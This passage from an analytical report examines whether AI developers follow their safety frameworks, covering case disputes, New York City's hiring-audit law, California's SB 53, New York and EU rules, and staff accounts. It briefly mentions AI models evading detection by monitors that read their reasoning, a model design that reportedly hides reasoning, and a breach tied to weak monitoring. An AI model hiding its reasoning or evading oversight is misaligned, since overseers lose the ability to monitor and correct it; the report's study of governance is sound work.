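The cases fit the four forms of failure (an empty label, drift in daily use, a rewritten rule and a means–ends gap) only roughly.

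| Case | Nearest form | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, misalignment safeguards | Rewritten rule, through a new interpretation | OpenAI may always have meant the narrower rule |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Rewritten rule, through an exception | xAI may never have meant the limit to cover programming models |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | Means–ends gap | MASK may predict real deception poorly |
| Deep Think update | Policy–practice gap, if Google skipped the tests | Google says it did further tests |
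| Hugging Face breach | Policy–practice gap, if California is right | The allegation is untested |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Policy–practice gap that nobody noticed | The cause may have been a simple error |
| Anthropic's August report | Means–ends gap | Anthropic published the report on time, and METR's evidence is partly secret |
| Astra, August 2026 | None: OpenAI acted on its threshold | The breach might have led to a pause anyway |
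| GPT-6.1 Astra | None: OpenAI acted on its tests | The model was also a flawed product |

Gradual drift is harder to find in these cases than the theory suggests. Showing it requires evidence that people once followed a practice and then slowly stopped. OpenAI's monitors may never have covered the hacking evaluations, in which case the gap existed from the start. The clearest pattern is that a company interprets a vague rule, or makes an exception to it, just when a product is ready. OpenAI and xAI both did this without first changing the text of their frameworks, so comparing successive versions would not have revealed it.

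None of these cases is a clear example of a safety measure that existed in name only, but checking companies against their own rules is unlikely to reveal one. The Midas Project could criticise xAI because xAI had set a limit, run the test and published a score above the limit. A company that never ran the test would have had no score to criticise. Anthropic's classifier gap is likewise public because Anthropic reported it. OpenAI appears most often in this list, but it also publishes long system cards and attracts more attention than most companies, so the count is poor evidence that it behaves worse than its competitors.

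The cases can't show how often companies break their rules either, because people chose them for being suspicious or remarkable. Suppose AI companies make 200 releases in a year and watchdogs report four apparent breaches. If the watchdogs checked every release, the rate is 2%. If they looked closely at only eight, the rate could be anywhere from 2% to almost 100%. Good conduct is also hard to count, because a team that delays a launch by a week to repeat a test will seldom announce it. Companies are most likely to publicise a delay when they expect praise or need to repair their reputation.

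A researcher could better estimate how often companies follow their own rules by listing every major release in a year, drawing 30 at random, and checking each against the company's framework in force on the release date. If the framework's wording was ambiguous, the company and a critic could each argue for an interpretation before anyone saw the test results. The public record would probably contain too little information to judge many of the 30.

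## What happened when safety measures became law

The public record is thin partly because AI companies have largely decided for themselves what to publish. New laws in California, New York State and the European Union remove some of that choice, and California can now fine large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. These laws are too recent to have produced much evidence of how companies respond. New York City's older law on hiring software took effect in July 2023, and both researchers and government auditors have studied how companies responded to it.

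### Bias audits in New York City

Many employers use software to score job applicants or filter them out, and the software can discriminate by race or sex. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

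The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If the software passes 90 of 300 male applicants (30%) and 21 of 100 female applicants (21%), the women's impact ratio is 0.7. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool passes women at a third of the rate for men still complies if the employer publishes the figure, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

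The employer also judges whether the law applies to it. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same program and have different legal duties because a manager at one says she gives an applicant's interview as much weight as the score. Outsiders cannot check how much weight she actually gives each.

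In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in autumn 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit report.

The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have decided that theirs didn't count, and some may have sent the notice by email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": the public can't tell whether a company is violating the law or is exempt from it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The law did affect at least one of the others, which said it had stopped using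 its tools for jobs in New York. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and compliance may differ for other kinds of jobs.

The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that figure. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold an audit, because one violation every day for a year would cost at most $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit that relied on the published figures could cost much more.

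Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find by November 2024 and concluded that even the published ones are poor evidence about bias. One reason is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. For example, an audit might count 100 men, of whom 50 passed, and 100 women, of whom 45 passed, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.9. If it left out 50 men, of whom 40 passed, and 50 women, of whom 10 passed, because they didn't state their sex, the true ratio is about 0.61. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8.

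### How the city enforced its law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by waiting for complaints, which is a weak method because applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer has used. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

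The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Because all 32 companies had already published an audit, even a careful review could only find flaws in attempts to comply and would miss employers that ignored the law completely.

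The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second point is weak, because the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has warned companies about harmful uses of algorithms and set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. His largest settlement so far, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, concerned workers' pay, not hiring software.

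### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes its main steps.

1. The law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.
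2. A large developer must write, publish and carry out a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company sets risk thresholds, chooses safeguards and takes account of recognised standards. The company must review it at least once a year.
3. Before it releases a new or substantially changed model, the company must publish a report on the model's abilities, its limitations and the results of safety assessments.
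4. The company must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of models, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
5. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Employees can sue over retaliation for raising concerns, but nobody else can sue a company for failing to comply.

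The threshold in the first step leaves less room for argument than Local Law 144 does, because an investigator can check how many calculations a company used. But companies seldom publish that number. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares AI laws, used outside estimates from May 2026 to conclude that the threshold would cover only OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had already published a compliance plan by then, so the estimates probably missed some models.

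### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 makes a company's framework binding but lets the company decide most of its content. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Suppose one company promises two weeks of attacks by an outside red team before every release, another promises "appropriate testing", and both then test a model for ten days. Only the first company has broken the law, although both models got the same scrutiny. Its lawyers will probably recommend the second company's wording for next year's framework. Before SB 53, a company that broke a detailed promise risked only embarrassment. Now it also risks a fine, and the law offers no reward for making such a promise.

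The fine is too small to explain much caution. Gallagher notes that Anthropic was reportedly earning nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. A penalty that a company can earn back so quickly gives it little reason to keep its promises or to avoid making them. A court's finding that the company broke a safety law could cost far more in lost customers and further lawsuits. Companies therefore probably do have an incentive to promise less, but its strength depends on how much they fear such a finding.

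Moving a promise out of the legal document may not remove the risk either. According to the Los Angeles Times, California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws against public nuisances and unfair or fraudulent business practices.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The company said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other companies already followed, and pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also noted that companies would have to answer publicly for the commitments in their frameworks or face fines.

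To comply with the law, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from that policy. It did so on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It was the first major AI company to publish such a plan. The framework describes how Anthropic assesses the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and how it protects its models' weights and responds to incidents. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, calls it significantly thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. At the time, the voluntary policy still contained the promise to pause.

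Anthropic described the compliance document as largely an evolution of practices it had followed for years. In version 3.0 of *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it said it kept two documents because it wanted the policy to stay focused on the most important catastrophic risks and would deal with additional or different legal requirements elsewhere. This is a good reason for a second document that covers more subjects, but it doesn't explain why the legally binding document should promise less on subjects that both cover, such as biological weapons. Nothing in SB 53's step-by-step requirements would have stopped Anthropic from repeating its stronger commitments in the binding document.

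Gallagher suggests that Anthropic tried to minimise its commitments when complying with the law. The documents fit that interpretation, but also ordinary legal caution, since few lawyers would advise a client to accept a duty that the law doesn't impose. Either way, California can enforce the vaguer document, while the more detailed one remains voluntary.

SB 53 would not have saved the pause commitment even if Anthropic had included it. Anthropic dropped the commitment two months later, and Gallagher observes that current laws don't stop a company from weakening its rules. The law can punish a company for breaking a promise, but the company can avoid that by withdrawing the promise first.

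### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its own compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It names four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For most of them it describes three tiers of increasing danger. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control, for example, if it can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when a monitor reads its written reasoning.

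The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI ignored the tiers in its next three major releases: GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Nolan and Forlini report that the system cards for these models assign no tiers and have no sections matching the four categories. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI therefore broke SB 53 at least three times. If a court agreed and counted each release as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

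OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework and published the results.

This answer works fairly well for cyberattacks. OpenAI confirmed Astra's "Critical" rating in *Path to Astra*, and the legal document's top cyber tier has almost the same definition as that level, so readers could work out Astra's tier.

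The answer is much weaker for loss of control, the category outsiders had most reason to ask about after the Hugging Face breach in July. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, so a reader can't translate one rating into the other.

The charge is weakest for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and lists no tiers for it, so the company had none to assign. It also says it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", so it could argue that a tier was impracticable in a particular case. It could also argue that it assigned tiers internally and had no duty to publish them. As in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on how one interprets its own wording.

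The omission is still unreasonable. OpenAI wrote the tiers for a public document, and the law requires it to summarise its safety assessments when it releases a model. Adding a short table of tiers to each system card would have taken almost no effort. If the tiers influenced OpenAI's decisions, the company should easily be able to say what they were. Otherwise, it produced them mainly to satisfy the law, which would be a clear case of adopting a safety measure in name only.

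### New York State and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53. The European Union's AI Act requires more. It gives developers of the most powerful models broad duties to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A separate Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the duties either way.

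| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ calculations | Above 10²⁶ calculations | Above 10²⁵ calculations, or smaller models that the EU's AI Office designates |
| Content of the framework | Mostly up to the company | Mostly up to the company | The company writes it, but it must be "state-of-the-art" |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the company must say whether it used any | Optional, but the company must say whether it used any | Required, with exceptions |
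| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

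The most important difference is that the code requires a framework to be "state-of-the-art". It defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR's 2025 template for such frameworks). In principle, a company can't meet this standard with a document that is merely easy to follow. An earlier version of the template shows the detail that the code calls for, including estimates of when the company's models will reach higher tiers of risk and of how well its safeguards work. But somebody has to decide what the state of the art is, and companies will know more about their own models than the AI Office does.

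The requirement for outside evaluation also has gaps. According to CSIS, a company can skip it if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find qualified experts. Both exceptions are sensible, since repeating a test on a nearly identical model adds little and few people are qualified to test for biological weapons. But a company under pressure to release a model could start using them routinely.

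A fine of 3% of revenue would give companies a much stronger reason to comply. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But if companies respond to large penalties by promising less, they should do so most in Europe. The code limits that response by setting a standard that doesn't depend on what the company promises.

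There has been little enforcement of any of these laws. New York's takes effect only in January 2027, and the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models dates from August 2026. Neither California nor the EU appears to have fined an AI developer under these rules. However, the California Department of Justice said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law while it investigated the Hugging Face breach, and the lawsuit followed in November. A lack of fines in a law's first year is weak evidence that it doesn't work, because investigations take time and companies may comply without being fined.

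### Who should write the rules

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has said that leaving the content open is arguably a strength of SB 53. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. Anthropic's quick biology tests support his view, since a 2023 law requiring them would already be out of date.

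Local Law 144 also partly supports his view. The city specified the formula for the impact ratio, and Gerchick and colleagues found that the required figures often don't reflect how employers use the tools. For example, when software scores applicants, the auditor must report how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could have a good ratio at the median and a very bad one among the people it interviews.

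Ball accepts some outside testing. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to evaluate the most capable models. The centre could recommend safeguards but not block a release. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes Ball as calling this reasonable. Ball thought testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified material, would keep the system from becoming one where companies need a licence to release a model.

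Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but she thinks companies shouldn't write them either. She wants minimum standards for what a framework contains, independent checks on whether companies follow it, and some barrier to weakening it. Her model is American financial accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules, and outside auditors check companies' accounts against them.

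A barrier to weakening safety commitments could backfire if it were the only requirement. A company that could never withdraw a promise would have trouble correcting a mistaken rule, and it would be even more careful about making promises. Minimum standards reduce the second problem because a company can't get below them by promising less. They also help with another problem Williams and Freund raise, that competitors may use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

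Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a way to get expert standards without leaving them to the companies. Under their plan, which Gallagher describes, the government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license competing private regulators to work out how to achieve them. The government might require, for example, that a model not give a novice significant help in making a pathogen. A licensed regulator would then design the tests, update them as models improved, and check each company it supervised. If the regulator's methods proved too weak, the government could take away its licence.

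Private regulators would be more flexible than a statute, but competition between them could be dangerous. If AI companies choose and pay their regulators, the most lenient one may attract the most business, as the trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests. The government could instead assign regulators to companies and pay them from a common fund, but the regulators would then have less reason to compete on quality. The government would also need a way to tell good regulators from bad ones before a catastrophe occurred. Nobody has yet set up such a system for AI.

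Independent checks have been hard to get into law. California's legislators added mandatory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final version. The sponsors of the RAISE Act initially included mandatory outside evaluation, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was dropped. Illinois kept mandatory outside evaluation in SB 315, which CSIS, in an analysis covering the period to June 2026, describes as recently approved.

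OpenAI now supports several stricter rules. The federal law it proposed in June would resemble the Illinois law and override state laws on the same risks. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing for signs that they could break into other organisations' systems. In October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it called for public institutions that support independent assessments. OpenAI had just learned from the Hugging Face breach how much damage a lack of monitoring could do, and a legal requirement would make its competitors pay for monitoring too. This is some evidence that companies don't always want the weakest possible law, and they may accept a demanding rule more readily when everyone has to follow it.

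The federal government still prefers voluntary promises. At the end of September 2026, leaders of six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a statement of principles with President Trump, committing to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Auditing an empty standard

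Independent audits are a good remedy for gaps between policy and practice because they could resolve many disputes that outsiders can only argue about. With access to OpenAI's records, an auditor could find out in a day or two whether anyone had assigned Astra a tier for loss of control. The possibility of an audit would also make it riskier for a company to publish rules it didn't intend to follow.

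Audits do nothing about a means–ends gap unless the standard requires something useful. Suppose one company's framework says it will apply "safeguards proportionate to the risk", while another's says its filters must stop 99% of independent attackers' attempts before it releases a model. Both companies pass their audits. The second company's pass is evidence about how well its filters work, while the first company's shows only that it had some safeguards and considered them proportionate. Gallagher makes the same point about Anthropic. She thinks an auditor would probably find that the company had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to satisfy.

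Auditors can't easily make up for a weak standard with their own judgement. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules for Local Law 144 leave the auditor to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A strict auditor and a lenient one could reach different conclusions about the same tool, and the employer chooses which one to hire.

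An audit requirement can leave the public worse informed if it sets no standard the software must meet. Under Local Law 144, an employer could comply by publishing an audit that showed its hiring software was biased. Yet Gerchick and colleagues recount that soon after the law took effect, news outlets told readers that companies now had to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias.

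## Interviews, surveys and statements from staff

An auditor can learn from a company's records whether it ran a safety test, but probably not whether a manager pressured the people who interpreted the result. Employees sometimes know, and some have told researchers, journalists or the public. Their accounts are the best evidence available about motives and undocumented pressure. But most of the accounts are hard to check, and the employees who speak out may not be typical.

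### Responsibility without authority

In two studies, researchers asked people who work on AI ethics inside companies what happens to their advice. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Both predate the first safety frameworks and deal mainly with problems such as biased algorithms, not catastrophes.

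Few of the people in the later study could stop a product. Their colleagues were mostly willing to help, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted advice that might delay a launch. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when major changes were hardest to make. One interviewee said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" if it gets in the way of a launch. Ethics staff therefore relied on persuasion. Another interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and offered to help them make a better product instead.

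Rakova and colleagues found that most organisations acted only after bad publicity or under pressure from regulators. Eleven of the 26 interviewees did their ethics work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Some raised concerns in meetings by asking what would happen if journalists found out.

Staff also had trouble proving that their work mattered. Product teams had targets for revenue or monthly users, but nobody had a comparable number for harm avoided. One intern had to find evidence that a company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, but he saw none that strong while he was there. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. A company could have required a score of 80% and got every team to comply without knowing whether 80%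 was fair, which would have created a means–ends gap.

The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues link such frequent reorganisations to agile development. The reorganisations cut ethics staff off from the people they had persuaded and from knowledge of what others had already tried. The designers of agile methods wanted teams to adjust their own work, not executives to keep reorganising departments, so this may be another case of a company using a method's name for a different practice.

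Speaking up could be risky. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch and saw no protection for himself if he did. Ali and colleagues report that staff from marginalised backgrounds felt these risks most.

Ali and colleagues think "ethics washing" is too simple a description of all this, despite its resemblance to nominal adoption, because staff sometimes got products changed. At a few companies, staff did not have to rely on persuasion alone. Some required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. Rakova and colleagues also heard of internal review boards and of procedures that held teams to their promises. Neither study checked how many products these procedures changed.

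Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The resulting sample could overstate or understate the problems. The researchers also told participants that they were studying barriers and challenges, which invites complaints. But people outside the ethics teams unintentionally supported part of the account. Of six product managers who answered a separate inquiry, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. A director at a large company said he had never needed its fairness team because ethical problems "rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

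### What senior leaders say

Many executives don't defend the policies they are responsible for. The American Arbitration Association's *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* (2026) reports a survey of 500 senior legal and executive leaders at large American and Canadian organisations. It found that 87% had some form of AI governance but only 22% said it was operating effectively. The association summarises the answers in *The AI Governance Gap*.

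| Description of the organisation's AI governance | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It works effectively in practice | 22% |
| It has good structures but inconsistent execution | 56% |
| It has a significant gap between policies and practices | 20% |

The headline figure makes the result look worse than it is. A leader who chose the middle answer may think the policy works most of the time, and only a fifth admitted to a significant gap. The 87% is also a lenient count, because the summary includes "principles or policies", which could include a one-page statement of intent.

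The association has an interest in finding a large gap, because it provides arbitration and other ways to settle disputes, and it says the survey is part of a wider effort that includes helping organisations build governance frameworks. The answers about specific procedures are more informative than the overall verdict, because respondents can interpret "effective" in many ways. Only 33% of respondents had a clear process for escalating problems with an AI system, while 42% dealt with incidents informally. Governance practices were applied during development and testing at 72% of organisations, but only 37% applied them when deciding whether a system was ready for use. Surgical teams similarly tended to skip the last part of their checklist, when everyone wanted to move on.

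Among organisations that used AI extensively, 63% reported having a clear escalation process, compared with 3% of those that used it little. The extensive users may have learned from experience that they needed one, or the organisations that used little AI may have had few problems to escalate.

Most of these organisations use AI rather than build the most advanced models. A bank's policy might cover whether staff may paste customers' details into a chatbot, rather than whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The 22% therefore doesn't estimate how many AI developers' safety frameworks work. The order in which organisations adopt the parts of a programme may apply more widely. IAPP's *Responsible AI Management Report*, based on an early 2023 survey of businesses that develop and use AI, found that risk assessments, management structures and ethical principles were the most common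 parts of their programmes. Measuring the programme's performance was less common.

### Pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky gives the most detailed inside account of how a safety framework affected the people who had to apply it. He writes that as Anthropic's staff prepared for the next capability thresholds in 2025, they generally understood the old policy to mean that a model above those thresholds would need protection against state-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much.

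A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company", and he thinks the public would gain little from it. He felt pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities and that safeguards were on schedule. He writes, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls", but he wishes the pressure hadn't existed.

No system card would reveal this, since a card contains the conclusion and not what its writers were afraid of finding. But Karnofsky's admission isn't clearly against his own interest, because he led the rewrite of the policy and the pressure is one of his main arguments for the change. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also objected that he stood to become very rich through his marriage when Anthropic sold shares to the public.

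His report of the pressure is still more convincing than his assurance that it did no harm. He advised on how to apply the policy, and people who bend a judgement under pressure usually believe the result is reasonable. Anthropic's public decisions are mixed evidence on whether the pressure did harm. It applied stricter safeguards in May 2025 without proof that they were needed, but that decision didn't require a pause. METR later found that a reassuring conclusion in the company's February 2026 risk report lacked adequate support. Pressure could explain this, but so could the difficulty of measuring the risk.

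Karnofsky expects honest risk reports to be easier to write now that an alarming conclusion has less drastic consequences. The early evidence is discouraging, since METR concluded that Anthropic's August report, written under the new policy, understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. One report isn't enough to show whether he is right, but companies also have other reasons to sound reassuring, including pressure from customers, investors and regulators.

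He also reveals that staff disagreed about whether the security standard Anthropic adopted in 2025 had to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights. Two teams could each have followed the standard as they understood it and still left a gap in security.

The old policy changed how people worked in at least one area, protecting models against jailbreaks. This required work from many departments with different bosses and priorities, and Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved its present level of protection without something very like the policy. He gives more credit to the public goal and the embarrassment of missing it than to the threat of a pause. He is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort, which makes his account more credible, because someone promoting the policy would have left that doubt out.

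Insiders can also give outsiders different impressions of the same promise. A critic who replied to Karnofsky says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky answers that he can't recall encountering such promises and has seen few specifics. Both may be right, since they talked to different people, and employees may have believed in a promise that their managers saw as a first draft.

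### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied disbanding it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological risk and cyberattacks separately. OpenAI says that these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin's original article, which she published without asking OpenAI for comment, concluded that no single team now had a complete overview.

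If only the team's name survives, the adoption is nominal. But OpenAI may instead have moved the same experts closer to the people who build the models. The interviews by Ali and colleagues give reasons to expect either result, since reorganisations broke up useful relationships but advice worked best when it came early. The important question is whether somebody still combines the separate assessments and can delay a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did badly in alignment tests, which suggests that somebody could still delay one.

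Several safety and ethics leaders had recently left OpenAI, as had several business executives, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Because both groups lost people, the departures are weak evidence of a retreat from safety in particular.

OpenAI made a similar change in 2024, when it closed its Superalignment team and said it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that week and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he also complained of a shortage of computing power, although OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its total. The complaint about computing power is better evidence than the one about priorities, because anyone with access to the company's records could check it.

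### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he says the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

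OpenAI's research leaders replied that they had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns. They also promised to keep working with outside assessors. Their note appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* summarises a later, more specific account by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI was looking for the source of an article about Astra's design, which reportedly makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. It suspected the three researchers of passing details to an outside safety researcher, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages. They deny leaking anything.

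Disappearing messages could be a sign of someone hiding a leak, or just of someone careful about security. OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish without exposing private matters or trade secrets. The researchers may also have broken a rule while doing work the company wanted, because nobody had told them exactly what they could share. In an open letter, they asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is inclined to believe the researchers and considers such rules an early test of the company's sincerity. But OpenAI had evidently tolerated some open criticism, since he also quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

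Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make later testimony from staff less reliable. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang wrote on X that she was worried employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If she is right, a lack of complaints to auditors at OpenAI next year will be weak evidence that there are no problems.

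### Doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety.

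OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back models even at a commercial cost, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

Two dozen people can show that a dispute exists, but not how many of the two companies' thousands of employees agree with them. Anonymity lets people speak without losing their jobs, but it also prevents readers from judging whether a source runs a safety team or heard about the problem secondhand. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had already described serious concern among researchers in August. The concern is therefore less likely to be a passing mood, although the same people may have spoken both times.

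A petition gives a better idea of the numbers. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed it, asking the US government to control the pace of AI development, and guessed that the signers were 8 to 10% of employees at the leading companies. But an employee can want the whole industry to slow down and still think their own company follows its safety rules.

If the staff who spoke to Axios think a model is too dangerous to release and the company doesn't release it, the company's safeguards may be working. If executives overruled these staff, or if staff used the model inside the company without adequate protection, their doubts would be evidence that the company had adopted its safeguards in name only. Business Today reports that researchers worry about internal testing and use.

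Statements from named employees are easier to assess. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Fortune (2026) reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found his departure more striking because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, which also helps explain the attention it received. Researchers who are satisfied and stay rarely get such coverage. People who have just resigned may also have grievances, or may need to convince themselves that the sacrifice was justified.

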